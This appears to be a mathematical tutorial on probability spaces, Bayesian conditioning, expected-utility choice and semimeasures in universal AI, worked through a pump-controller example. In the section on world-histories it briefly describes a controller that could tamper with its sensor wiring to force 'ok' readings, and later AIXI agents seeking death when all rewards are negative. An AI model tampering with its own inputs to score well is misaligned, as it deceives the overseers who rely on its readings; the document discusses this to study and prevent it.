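# Probability spaces and credence measures in decision rules for AI systems

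## The parts of the decision rule, in a worked example

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing an action based on the available information. Researchers use decision theory's standard rule for choices under uncertainty both to design AI systems that act and to describe what such systems do. Its inputs are the ways the world could go, degrees of belief about them, the evidence received so far, and a value for each way the world could go. The rule selects the action with the highest expected utility, which is the action's average value weighted by the degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reduces the theory to the slogan that one should choose the act with the greatest expected utility.

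An AI system's safety depends on its beliefs as well as its values. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza. The drone's goal is harmless, but if its map marks a highway as the destination, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

A controller must either run a pump or leave it stopped. The pump's valve is cracked with probability 0.1, and the controller cannot directly observe whether it is. A sensor gives an alarm with probability 0.8 if the valve is cracked and 0.1 if it is sound; otherwise it reports "ok". Running the pump is worth +10 if the valve is sound and −100 if it is cracked. Leaving it stopped is worth 0 in either case.

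### Histories, events and the measure

A world-history, written ω, is a complete course of events, detailed enough to settle everything the decision depends on. In this case, the valve's state, the sensor's reading and the controller's action together determine the history. Each can take two values, so Ω, the set of all histories, has eight members. Each row below covers two histories, one in which the pump runs and one in which it stops.

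| Valve | Reading | Probability | Value if the pump runs | Value if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cracked | alarm | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | −100 | 0 |
| cracked | ok | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | −100 | 0 |
| sound | alarm | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | +10 | 0 |
| sound | ok | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | +10 | 0 |

An event is a set of histories that has a probability. "The valve is cracked" is the event containing the four histories in the top two rows. The collection of all events, F, must contain Ω, the complement of every event in it, and the union of any sequence of events in it. So if "cracked" and "alarm" have probabilities, "not cracked" and "cracked or alarm" have them too. With eight histories, F can hold all 256 subsets of Ω.

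The measure P assigns each event a number, and the triple (Ω, F, P) is a probability space. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published the usual axioms for P in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets them out in this form:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- P(Ω) = 1.
- If A and B have no history in common, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

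The four probabilities in the table sum to 1, as the second axiom requires. The third axiom lets us add them to get the probability of any larger event: P(cracked) = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, P(alarm) = 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, and P(ok) = 0.83.

Kolmogorov strengthened the third axiom to countable additivity, under which the sum also holds for an infinite sequence of events, no two of which overlap. This makes no difference with eight histories, but it can with infinitely many, as when the pump has no last day of service. Suppose the probability that the valve first cracks on day one is 0.05, on day two 0.025, and so on, halving each day. These probabilities sum to 0.1. Finite additivity implies only that the probability that the valve ever cracks is at least 0.1, while countable additivity implies that it is exactly 0.1. The stronger axiom remains controversial, and Kolmogorov described his restriction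 to models that satisfy it as arbitrary.

A random variable is a function that assigns a value to each history. The reading is a random variable with values "alarm" and "ok". The worth of a history ω, written u(ω), is another, with values +10, −100 and 0.

The table leaves one thing open, namely how the probability of each row divides between its two histories. A policy settles that. It is a function from what the agent has seen and done so far to its next action, or to probabilities of actions. Levine writes the probability of a whole history as a product of the probabilities of the world's states, of the observations given those states, and of the actions that the policy chooses. For the pump the product is

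P(valve) × P(reading | valve) × P(action | reading).

The policy "run on ok, stop on alarm" assigns the history "sound, ok, run" all 0.81 of their shared row and assigns "sound, ok, stop" 0.

### What a reading does to the credences

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. P is a credence measure when it represents the degrees of belief of a specified party, here the controller. Most Bayesians hold that credences ought to obey the axioms above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this norm Probabilism, and philosophers have offered several competing arguments for it.

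Learning something changes the credences through conditional probability. The probability of A given E is

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided P(E) > 0.

The controller sets the probability of every history incompatible with E to zero, then multiplies the other probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. After an alarm, the two "ok" rows get probability zero. Dividing the remaining 0.08 and 0.09 by their sum, 0.17, gives a credence of 0.47 in a crack and 0.53 in a sound valve. After "ok", the credence in a crack is 0.02/0.83 = 0.024. The credence measure is called the prior before the reading and the posterior after it.

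Bayes' rule is the same calculation with its inputs rearranged:

P(cracked | alarm) = P(alarm | cracked) × P(cracked) / P(alarm) = 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.17 = 0.47.

The rearrangement is useful because the quantities on the right are often easier to obtain. The section *Probability* in an artificial-intelligence textbook gives the example of a light switch. The electrician who installed it years ago cannot know whether it is broken now, but can specify how a broken switch behaves. The prior for a break depends on the switch's maker and age. Likewise, a sensor's manufacturer can measure how often the sensor misses a crack without knowing how common cracks are in a particular plant.

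An alarm is eight times as probable with a crack as without one, so it raises the odds of a crack from 1:9 to 8:9. Although the sensor detects four in five cracks, a crack is still slightly less likely than not after an alarm, because uncracked valves are common enough to produce more alarms than cracked ones do.

### The choice

The expected utility of an action a, given evidence E, is the sum over histories

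EU(a | E) = Σ P(ω | E, a) × u(ω).

In the pump example, the value depends only on the valve's condition and the action, and the action doesn't change the valve's condition. If p is the current credence that the valve is cracked, running is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p, and stopping is worth 0. The two are equal at p = 1/11, or about 0.091.

| Evidence | Credence in a crack | Expected utility of running | Better action |
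|---|---|---|---|
| no reading | 0.1 | −1 | stop |
| ok | 0.024 | 7.35 | run |
| alarm | 0.47 | −41.8 | stop |

In all three rows the valve is more likely sound than cracked, so a controller that assumed the most likely state would run the pump every time, even after an alarm. *Probability* gives an everyday example of this mistake. A driver who assumes there will be no accident doesn't bother with a seat belt, and one who assumes there will be an accident stays at home, so neither wears a seat belt.

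We can use the same numbers to value each policy as a whole. Always stopping is worth 0 and always running is worth −1. Running only on "ok" is worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.1, and running only on an alarm is worth −7.1. The best policy takes the better action after each reading, and this holds generally for an agent that maximizes an average. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves this for a single decision with a hidden state, and adds that such an agent needs to keep only the posterior from its observation. The pump controller could discard the reading once it had stored the posterior, 0.024 or 0.47. The sensor adds 6.1, since the best the controller can do without it is 0.

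Probabilities and values enter the formula separately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same division for a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, with a table of outcomes for each act in each state of the world. The paper relies on the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that a probability for the states and a utility for the outcomes together represent preferences over acts if those preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is that the value of an outcome does not depend on which state produced it.

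An observer who knows the values can also infer the controller's credence from its actions. Suppose the loss from running with a crack is L instead of 100. Without a reading, running is then worth 9 − 0.1L, so the controller switches from running to stopping as L passes 90. The observer can infer the credence of 0.1 from that switch alone. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses this kind of inference to check whether the probabilities a language model states fit the choices it makes. It treats exact maximization as possibly too strict a standard, and allows for agents that are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one.

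### Credence, chance and frequency

The figure 0.1 could be the controller's credence, or it could be a relative frequency, the share of cracked valves in some class of valves. It could also be an objective chance, a physical probability that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, such as the probability that a radium atom decays within a year.

The valve is already either cracked or sound, so nothing about its present state remains to chance, but a credence of 0.1 is sensible for a controller that cannot look inside. A technician who has looked has a credence of 0 or 1, which does not contradict the controller's. The lecture notes *Belief as Probability* point out that when two people hold different opinions about a chance or a frequency, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two people can have different credences without either being wrong.

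Frequency is also difficult to apply to a single valve, because the valve belongs to several classes, including valves of its make, valves of its age, and valves in this plant, and the share of cracked valves may differ in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the reference class problem. In a class that contains only this valve, the frequency of cracked valves is either 0 or 1.

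Chances and frequencies still affect what the credence should be. Under the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, an agent's initial credence in A, given that the chance of A is x, should be x. The principle does not apply to an agent who has evidence about the outcome beyond its chance. For example, someone who has seen the coin land heads should not keep a credence of one half in heads.

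Frequencies can also be used to test a predictor's probabilities. Simeone calls a predictor calibrated if, among the occasions when it gives an event a certain probability, the event happens in that proportion. A calibrated predictor can still lead to poor decisions. If one valve in ten is cracked, a controller that ignores its sensor and always puts the probability of a crack at 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but it stops the pump every time and earns 0. A controller that conditions on the sensor reading earns 6.1 on average.

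That average is the controller's estimate, and it is correct only if the world matches the model. If three valves in ten were cracked, the policy of running on "ok" would earn 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.3 per decision, but the controller would still compute 6.1.

### What the example takes for granted

The eight histories are a modeling choice, and they leave out some possibilities, such as a hairline crack that leaks but holds, or a dead sensor that reports "ok" whatever the state of the valve. The controller has no event for these possibilities, so no reading can lead it to assign them any probability. The choice of histories also limits how finely the controller can distinguish outcomes by value. Every run with a sound valve gets +10, however the run goes.

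The prior of 0.1 also came from outside the mathematics. The axioms fix only the probabilities of Ω, which is 1, and the empty set, which is 0. Without a sensor reading, a small change in the prior can reverse the decision, since lowering it from 0.1 to 0.09 makes running worth +0.1. With the sensor, the prior matters less, because the best policy is to run on "ok" and stop on an alarm for any prior between 1/81 (about 0.012) and 9/29 (about 0.31). Below that range the controller should run even after an alarm, and above it the controller should stop even after "ok". *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space* (2026) concerns a worse case, in which agents condition on partial information about the objective probabilities, but their prior leaves them either indifferent or wrong whichever piece of information they get.

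It is also unclear whether "ok" correctly describes what the controller learned. In *Probability*, a delivery robot's evidence is the pattern its sensor received, not the presence of a person in front of it. The evidence must also include everything observed. Suppose the link to the pump loses half of all alarms and displays "ok" instead. A displayed "ok" then has probability 0.6 with a crack and 0.95 without one. After a displayed "ok", the credence in a crack is 0.066 rather than 0.024, and running the pump is worth 2.8 rather than 7.35.

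An engineer who sees in the log that the pump ran can infer that the sensor reported "ok" and lower the credence in a crack to 0.024. But the controller cannot make the valve sounder by deciding to run the pump. If it treated its own running as ordinary evidence before any reading came in, the ratio formula would give running a value of 7.35 instead of −1. Levine illustrates the difference with smoke. Seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but switching on a smoke machine need not. *Belief as Probability* draws the same distinction in ordinary language. If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did; but if he hadn't written it, probably nobody else would have. The ratio formula handles only the first kind of supposition. An action may also change the thing in doubt, as when the pressure of a running pump cracks a sound valve. The table cannot represent this, because each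 row keeps its probability whichever action the controller takes. Simeone explicitly assumes the same restriction.

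## World-histories and the events that can be given probabilities

The eight histories in the pump example describe a single decision. For a system that keeps acting, the designer must choose how long the histories run and what they record.

### What a history records

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, part of which is a reward. The sequence of actions and percepts is the interaction history. Hutter's universal agent, now known as AIXI, chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, averaging over all the environments that a program could compute. Interaction histories suit such an agent because they assume very little about the world. An environment is any rule that gives probabilities for the next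 percept, possibly using the entire history.

The drawback is that different worlds can produce the same interaction history. A sound valve with a working sensor can produce a long run of "ok" readings, and so can a cracked valve with a sensor stuck at "ok". A value function on interaction histories must rate the two runs equally, so it values the readings and not the condition of the valve. If the controller could tamper with the sensor's wiring, forcing the reading to "ok" would score as highly as having a sound valve. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this problem self-delusion. He argues that designers can avoid it with model-based utility functions, which assign value to states in the agent's model of the environment rather than to its inputs.

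Such a utility function needs histories with a hidden state. The histories in the pump example include one, the valve's condition, which the controller never sees. But the readings alone cannot establish what a hidden state stands for. Suppose a second model swaps the labels "cracked" and "sound". It gives a crack a prior probability of 0.9, and its sensor raises an alarm for one in ten cracked valves and eight in ten sound ones. The two models assign the same probability to every sequence of readings, however long, so the readings cannot favor either. Yet after "ok", the probability of a crack is 0.024 under the first model and 0.976 under the second, and running the pump is worth 7.35 and about −97, respectively. A controller that sees only readings needs prior knowledge of the sensor to choose between the models.

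This is harder when the system learns its own model. Hibbard expects future systems to learn models more complex than human mental models, and argues that this will make it difficult to design safeguards into them. A designer who wants to assign a value to the valve's condition must first find the valve in the model.

In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the full state, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A history is then a sequence of states and actions, often called a trajectory. Values can refer directly to the valve, but the model cannot represent a controller that is unsure whether the valve is cracked. The state must also include anything in the past that affects the future, such as the number of starts if every start weakens the valve. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do not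 assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, because in a complex environment an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice.

A complete physical history includes everything that happens, even to the controller's own hardware. It determines whether a log is true or corrupted, and it can include events after someone has switched the controller off. However, a physical description has no entries marked "reading" or "action", so the designer needs a further rule to identify them. Nobody can write out such a history for a real plant, let alone define a measure over all possible histories.

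Each physical history determines what the agent saw and did, so the coarser interaction history is a random variable on the physical histories. A measure on physical histories therefore fixes a measure on interaction histories. Different measures on physical histories can give the same measure on interaction histories, as the two models with swapped labels show.

### Four forms of hypothesis

The mathematical forms of a hypothesis about the world differ in two respects. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's behavior as an input, while a third-person hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent. A static hypothesis gives probabilities to entire histories at once, while a dynamic one gives a starting point and a rule for getting from each step to the next.

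| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | A measure on complete world-histories | A measure on starting states, and a rule giving the probabilities of the next state |
| First-person | For each policy, a measure on interaction histories | A measure on hidden starting states, and a rule that takes a state and an action and gives the probabilities of the next observation and state |

The pump model is first-person and dynamic. The measure on whole histories that it gives for each policy is the static form.

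Some of the other conversions need extra assumptions. A measure on whole histories gives a rule for each next state only if the current state contains everything in the past that bears on the future. If it doesn't, the modeler can enlarge the state until it does, if necessary to include the entire past. Converting a third-person hypothesis to a first-person one requires a way to read the agent's policy and percepts off a world-history. The modeler can then condition on the event that the agent follows a given policy. Conditioning in this way treats the agent's own behavior as evidence about the rest of the world, which some decision theorists dispute.

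Third-person hypotheses can easily describe a world in which the agent no longer exists. In a first-person hypothesis, the percepts stop, and the modeler has to decide what that means.

### From finite beginnings to endless histories

Suppose the pump controller takes a reading every day forever. The valve's condition never changes, and given that condition, the sensor's errors on different days are independent. Each day has two possible readings and two possible actions, so there are 4ⁿ possible records after n days, or about 10¹⁸ after a month. No list, even an infinite one, could include all the endless records, and in this example each of them has probability 0. A table of probabilities for individual histories, like the one for the single decision, would therefore contain only zeros.

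The construction starts instead from finite beginnings. A cylinder set is the set of all endless histories that share a given beginning, and its probability is the probability of that beginning. For example, one cylinder set contains every history that starts "ok, run, ok, run", whatever happens from the third day on.

The chain rule supplies these probabilities. Cohen and Hutter write the probability of the first t steps as

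P(h₁ … hₜ) = π(a₁) ν(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) ν(e₂ | h₁, a₂) × … × π(aₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁) ν(eₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, aₜ).

Here aₖ is the action at step k, eₖ is the percept, and hₖ is the pair. The policy π gives the probability of each action given the history so far, and the environment ν gives the probability of each percept given that history and the latest action. In the pump example, the reading comes before the action, so the percept's factor comes before the action's in each step.

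Under the policy "run on ok, stop on alarm", every policy factor is 1 and only the readings matter. Averaging over the two conditions of the valve gives the probabilities for the first two days:

| First two readings | Probability |
|---|---|
| ok, ok | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.733 |
| ok, alarm | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.097 |
| alarm, ok | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.097 |
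| alarm, alarm | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.073 |

The second reading depends on the first, because the first is evidence about the valve. The probability that the second reading is "ok" is 0.733/0.83 = 0.88 after a first "ok" and 0.097/0.17 = 0.57 after an alarm. A modeler could specify these conditional probabilities directly, without mentioning the valve. Hutter proves a general equivalence of this sort, in which a probability distribution over deterministic environments and a set of conditional probabilities for percepts, given the agent's actions, lead to the same optimal agent.

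The probabilities in the table also satisfy the consistency condition that the probability of a beginning equals the sum of the probabilities of all the beginnings that extend it by one day. For example, the two rows that begin with "ok" sum to 0.83, the probability of "ok" on the first day alone.

The event "an alarm sounds on some day" is not a cylinder set but a union of infinitely many of them, and F must contain such unions too. A σ-algebra is any collection that meets the conditions on F. Here F is the smallest σ-algebra that contains every cylinder set, which means that the cylinder sets generate it. Vidmar (2026), in *Probability with Measure*, remarks that one can seldom list the members of a σ-algebra but can often list a set of generators.

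Two theorems show, from different starting points, that probabilities for the beginnings determine probabilities for everything in F. *Method I revisited* (2026) describes one of them, Kolmogorov's extension theorem, as the basic existence theorem for measures of this kind. The theorem starts with a probability measure for every finite set of time steps. If these measures are consistent with one another, exactly one measure on the endless histories agrees with them all. The set of possible outcomes at each step must be regular enough for the theorem to apply. Compact metric spaces qualify, and finite sets of actions and percepts are the simplest example.

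Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't require time to come in steps. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) gives a computer-checkable proof for an arbitrary set of times. In continuous time, however, the σ-algebra contains only events that depend on countably many moments, which complicates safety conditions. "The pressure never exceeds the limit" depends on uncountably many moments, so it need not be an event unless the modeler adds an assumption, for instance that pressure varies continuously.

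The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem starts from a rule for each next step, which is closer to how an agent and its environment work. In *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, Marion (2025) states that if each step has a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next outcome, then for each starting point exactly one measure on infinite histories fits all the rules. The theorem needs no regularity condition, and the user doesn't have to check consistency, because probabilities built up step by step are automatically consistent. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies the theorem to an algorithm that searches for a function's minimum by querying one point at a time, choosing each based on the earlier answers. A measure on infinite sequences is needed to state that the queries converge to a minimum with probability 1.

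The difficult part of the proof is countable additivity. Marion reduces it to the claim that if no history belongs to every event in a shrinking sequence, where each event depends on finitely many steps, then the events' probabilities fall to 0. Suppose instead that the probabilities all stay at or above some positive number ε. Then there is a first step after which every event in the sequence still has conditional probability at least ε, then a second step with the same property, and so on. These steps form an infinite history that belongs to every event, which contradicts the assumption that no history does.

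### Why some sets are not events

With eight histories, all 256 subsets could be events. Some subsets may have to be excluded when histories are endless, even if each history is just an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. A version of Giuseppe Vitali's 1905 argument about lengths shows why.

When a fair coin is tossed endlessly, some sets of possible sequences cannot be given a probability. Two sequences belong to the same class if they differ in only finitely many places. Let V contain exactly one sequence from each class. For each finite set of positions, reversing the tosses in those positions in every member of V gives a copy of V. Each endless sequence belongs to exactly one copy, because it differs from the chosen member of its class in exactly one finite set of positions. Reversing a fair coin's tosses leaves probabilities unchanged, so all the copies would have the same probability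 as V. There are countably many copies and together they make up Ω, so by countable additivity their probabilities would have to sum to 1. But infinitely many equal probabilities sum either to 0 or to infinity, so V cannot have a probability.

A measure that is only finitely additive can cover every subset, so sets like V are excluded only because we require countable additivity. Vidmar holds that countable additivity is not essential but can usually be assumed without serious loss. Excluding V matters little in practice because nobody can construct it explicitly. Its definition relies on the axiom of choice, which lets us choose an element from each of infinitely many classes without a rule for choosing. F contains every set an engineer can build from finite beginnings by taking complements and countable unions.

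Hibbard argues for defining AI systems with finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. This would avoid the difficulty, because every set of histories is then an event again. But the designer must fix a last step, and saying that something never happens then means only that it doesn't happen before that step.

### Never failing

A safety requirement often takes the form "this never happens". Let Aₙ be the event that the pump has not failed by the end of day n. Each Aₙ contains the next, and the histories that belong to all of them are those in which the pump never fails. "Never fails" is therefore an event. Vidmar proves that a probability measure is continuous from above, which here means that

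P(never fails) = the limit of P(Aₙ) as n grows.

Suppose a pump fails each day with probability 0.001 if it has survived until then. It survives a year with probability 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69 and ten years with probability 0.026. The probability of survival approaches 0 as the number of days grows, so the pump eventually fails with probability 1. Ω still contains histories in which the pump never fails, but together they have probability 0.

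Now suppose the daily chance of failure falls as the pump gets older, and is 1/k² on day k for k = 2, 3, and so on. Each factor in the product is 1 − 1/k² = (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², and most of the terms cancel. The probability of surviving through day n is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/n²) = (n + 1)/(2n).

The second pump's survival probability is 0.75 after day 2, 0.55 after day 10, and exactly 1/2 in the limit. The choice between the pumps depends on the time horizon. The first pump is more likely to survive through day 365, with probability 0.69 against 0.50 for the second, but only the second has a positive probability of never failing.

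A pump can have probability 0 of never failing even if its daily chance of failure shrinks toward 0. If the chance is 1/k on day k, starting on day 2, the probability of no failure through day n is 1/n, which goes to 0. Provided no single day makes failure certain, the probability of never failing is positive exactly when the daily chances have a finite sum. If someone repairs the pump after each failure and the sum is finite, then by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the pump fails only finitely many times, with probability 1.

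These limits depend on countable additivity, as does the chance that the valve ever cracks. Under finite additivity alone, the second pump's probability of never failing could be any value from 0 to 1/2.

A single failure refutes the requirement "the pump never fails", but no finite record can confirm it. A finite record can confirm requirements such as "the pump restarts eventually" but cannot refute them. It can neither confirm nor refute others, such as "the pump restarts after every stop". All three requirements are events in F if the histories record the pump's failures, stops and restarts. If the histories contain only readings and actions, "the sensor never raises an alarm" is an event, but "the valve never cracks" is not, because the histories do not record the valve's condition.

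Cohen and Hutter study an agent that sometimes hands a decision to a mentor, who may be a human, and otherwise plans for the worst case among the world-models it finds most probable. They prove that, for an event E of this type that has not yet happened, the designers can make the probability that the agent never takes the action that first causes E as close to 1 as they like. E could be a kind of accident that nobody has described to the agent. The probability covers the agent's whole lifetime, whereas a daily limit of 0.001 on the chance of an accident would permit an accident eventually with probability 1. The result assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, and computing the agent's beliefs is generally intractable.

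Endless histories can also leave a decision rule without a best choice. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time step at which it presses. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that, for any margin, a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility to within that margin. A utility of 1 for never failing and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because a failure can follow any failure-free beginning.

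### When the probabilities fall short of one

In the pump example, the probabilities of the possible continuations always add up to the probability of the beginning. This is not true of every hypothesis that AIXI considers. Each hypothesis corresponds to a program that uses random bits to produce percepts in response to actions. Some of these programs produce a few percepts and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so a mixture of all programs includes them.

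The result is a semimeasure. For every beginning x it satisfies

ν(x) ≥ the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a,

and the difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at x. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one universal semimeasure as the distribution of what a universal machine prints when its input is a stream of random bits. The loss at x is then the probability that the machine prints x and nothing more.

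In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a program prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s. The sequences that start with 0 and those that start with 1 each get probability 1/4, but all sequences together get 1. Additivity therefore fails, and the missing 1/2 needs an interpretation before anyone can compute an expected utility.

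On one reading, the missing probability is the chance that the history ends. Wyeth and Hutter prove that when the finite histories are added to Ω, exactly one ordinary probability measure fits the semimeasure. In the example, this measure gives 1/2 to the empty history and spreads the other 1/2 over the infinite histories. The designer then has to assign a utility to each finite history.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, had already interpreted an ending as the agent's death, since an agent that receives no more percepts takes no more actions. They proved that, for an agent that maximizes reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth 0, although nobody has specified that value. An agent that knows its environment avoids actions that lead to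 certain death if all rewards are zero or more and some available action has positive value, but seeks out such actions if all rewards are negative.

Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its survival the longer it survives, whatever the true risk. Each step it survives shifts weight toward programs that predicted survival. For example, a program with a 0.001 chance of ending each day loses about 97% of its weight over ten years relative to an otherwise identical program with no chance of ending. The agent may still assign a high probability of death to actions it doesn't take.

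On the other reading, the missing probability represents total ignorance. The program has stopped making predictions, but the world goes on. The semimeasure then stands for a credal set, containing every probability measure that gives each event at least as much as the semimeasure does. In the coin example, the probability that the first symbol is 0 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which for a utility u that is never negative is

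∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

For an ordinary probability measure, this equals the expected utility. For these semimeasures, it equals the lowest expected utility among the measures in the credal set. In effect, the missing probability at x goes to the worst possible continuation of x.

When 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, just as death does. Otherwise they can disagree. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses action 1 or 2 at each step and gets a reward equal to the action's number, but action 2 ends the history with probability 1/2 before its reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. On the death reading, always choosing 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose 1.

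On the ignorance reading, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at each step, because no lower reward exists. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of always choosing 2. The increase is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 + … = 2/3, which brings the total to 4/3 and makes always choosing 2 the better of the two policies.

Solomonoff proposed a third treatment, normalization, which scales up the probabilities of the available continuations until they sum to 1. In this example, action 2 then carries no risk. The table gives the value of both policies under each treatment, first with the original rewards and then with every reward lowered by 2, so that the actions give rewards of −1 and 0.

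| Treatment of the missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1, lowered rewards | Always 2, lowered rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Lowering every reward by the same amount normally leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Here it changes the ranking only on the death reading, because the value of death stays at 0 while the rewards fall. Counting each step after death as −2 would restore the original ranking. The ignorance reading also removes the incentive to seek death when all rewards are negative, because it assigns the missing probability the lowest reward from that point on.

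The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter show that if a program can approximate the utility function and the semimeasure from below, then a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. On the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative.

No conclusive argument supports either reading. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop producing output where the agent would die. A program may stop for reasons unrelated to any danger to the agent. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst, and suggest looking for a better-founded normalization as an alternative. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the work, Wyeth describes it as an early conference paper without complete proofs and says that any application to safety would come much later.

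## Why credences should form a probability measure, and whose they are

The pump controller's credences of 0.1 in "cracked" and 0.9 in "sound" satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms. A designer could instead build a controller that gives credence 0.6 to each, so its credences in two exclusive and exhaustive possibilities sum to 1.2. Such credences are defective according to four well-known arguments, which derive the axioms from requirements on bets, accuracy, preferences and how plausibilities combine.

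### Bets that lose in every case

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti based an argument on it, with three premises:

1. An agent with credence x in an event should be willing to buy or sell, for x, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.
2. If the agent's credences violate the axioms, someone can offer it a Dutch book at those prices.
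3. An agent should not be open to a Dutch book.

An agent's credences should therefore satisfy the axioms. The controller with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 pays 0.60 for a bet on "cracked" and 0.60 for a bet on "sound". Exactly one bet pays 1, so the controller spends 1.20, gets back 1, and loses 0.20 either way. If its credences were 0.4 and 0.4, it would sell both bets for a total of 0.80 and pay out 1, again losing 0.20.

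Credences that satisfy the axioms are safe from any finite Dutch book. Each bet has an expected value of 0 by the agent's own measure, so any finite set of bets does too. A set that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

Similar bets support the ratio formula for conditional probability. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introductory essay on rational choice and AI, an agent prices bets that pay 1 at 0.60 for an event Q, 0.70 for R given Q, and 0.20 for Q and R together. Under the formula, the last price should be 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. A bookmaker sells the agent ten bets on Q and ten on R given Q, and buys ten bets on Q and R together from the agent. The bets on R given Q are refunded if Q fails. The bookmaker gains 4 if Q fails and 1 if Q happens, whether or not R does.

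The main objection is that a person's willingness to bet may not match her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hates the anxiety of gambling and reasonably refuses even a cheap bet on something she is confident of. Buying and selling bets at the same price is also unwise, since a customer who wants to trade may know something the bettor does not. Finally, the threat of losing money seems to be a practical reason, rather than an epistemic one, for a norm about belief.

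Defenders reply that the bets only expose an existing inconsistency. Together, the two bets are certain to pay 1, yet the controller values them at a total of 1.20 when it considers them separately. This reply assumes that two bets are worth the sum of their separate values.

De Finetti allowed that an agent may have no betting price, and so no credence, for some events. He held that the argument requires only that the agent's existing credences can be extended to a probability measure. Some Bayesians go further and drop the requirement that a single measure represent the agent's credences.

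### Credences that are less accurate in every case

The philosopher James Joyce's 1998 argument is based on accuracy and does not mention action. Credences are more accurate the closer they are to 1 for true propositions and to 0 for false ones. The squared error, or Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between the credences and these values. Suppose the credence that the valve is cracked and the credence that it is sound are both 0.6. If the valve is cracked, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and it is the same if the valve is sound. If both credences are 0.5, the squared error is lower in either case, at 0.50.

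The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* presents Joyce's argument that rational credences satisfy the probability axioms. His first premise is that inaccuracy is the only epistemic fault a credence can have, and that any legitimate measure of inaccuracy meets certain conditions, which squared error satisfies. His second is that it is irrational to adopt an option when another is better in every case. He then proved that whenever credences over finitely many propositions violate the axioms, some other credences are more accurate in every case, so the original credences are irrational by the second premise.

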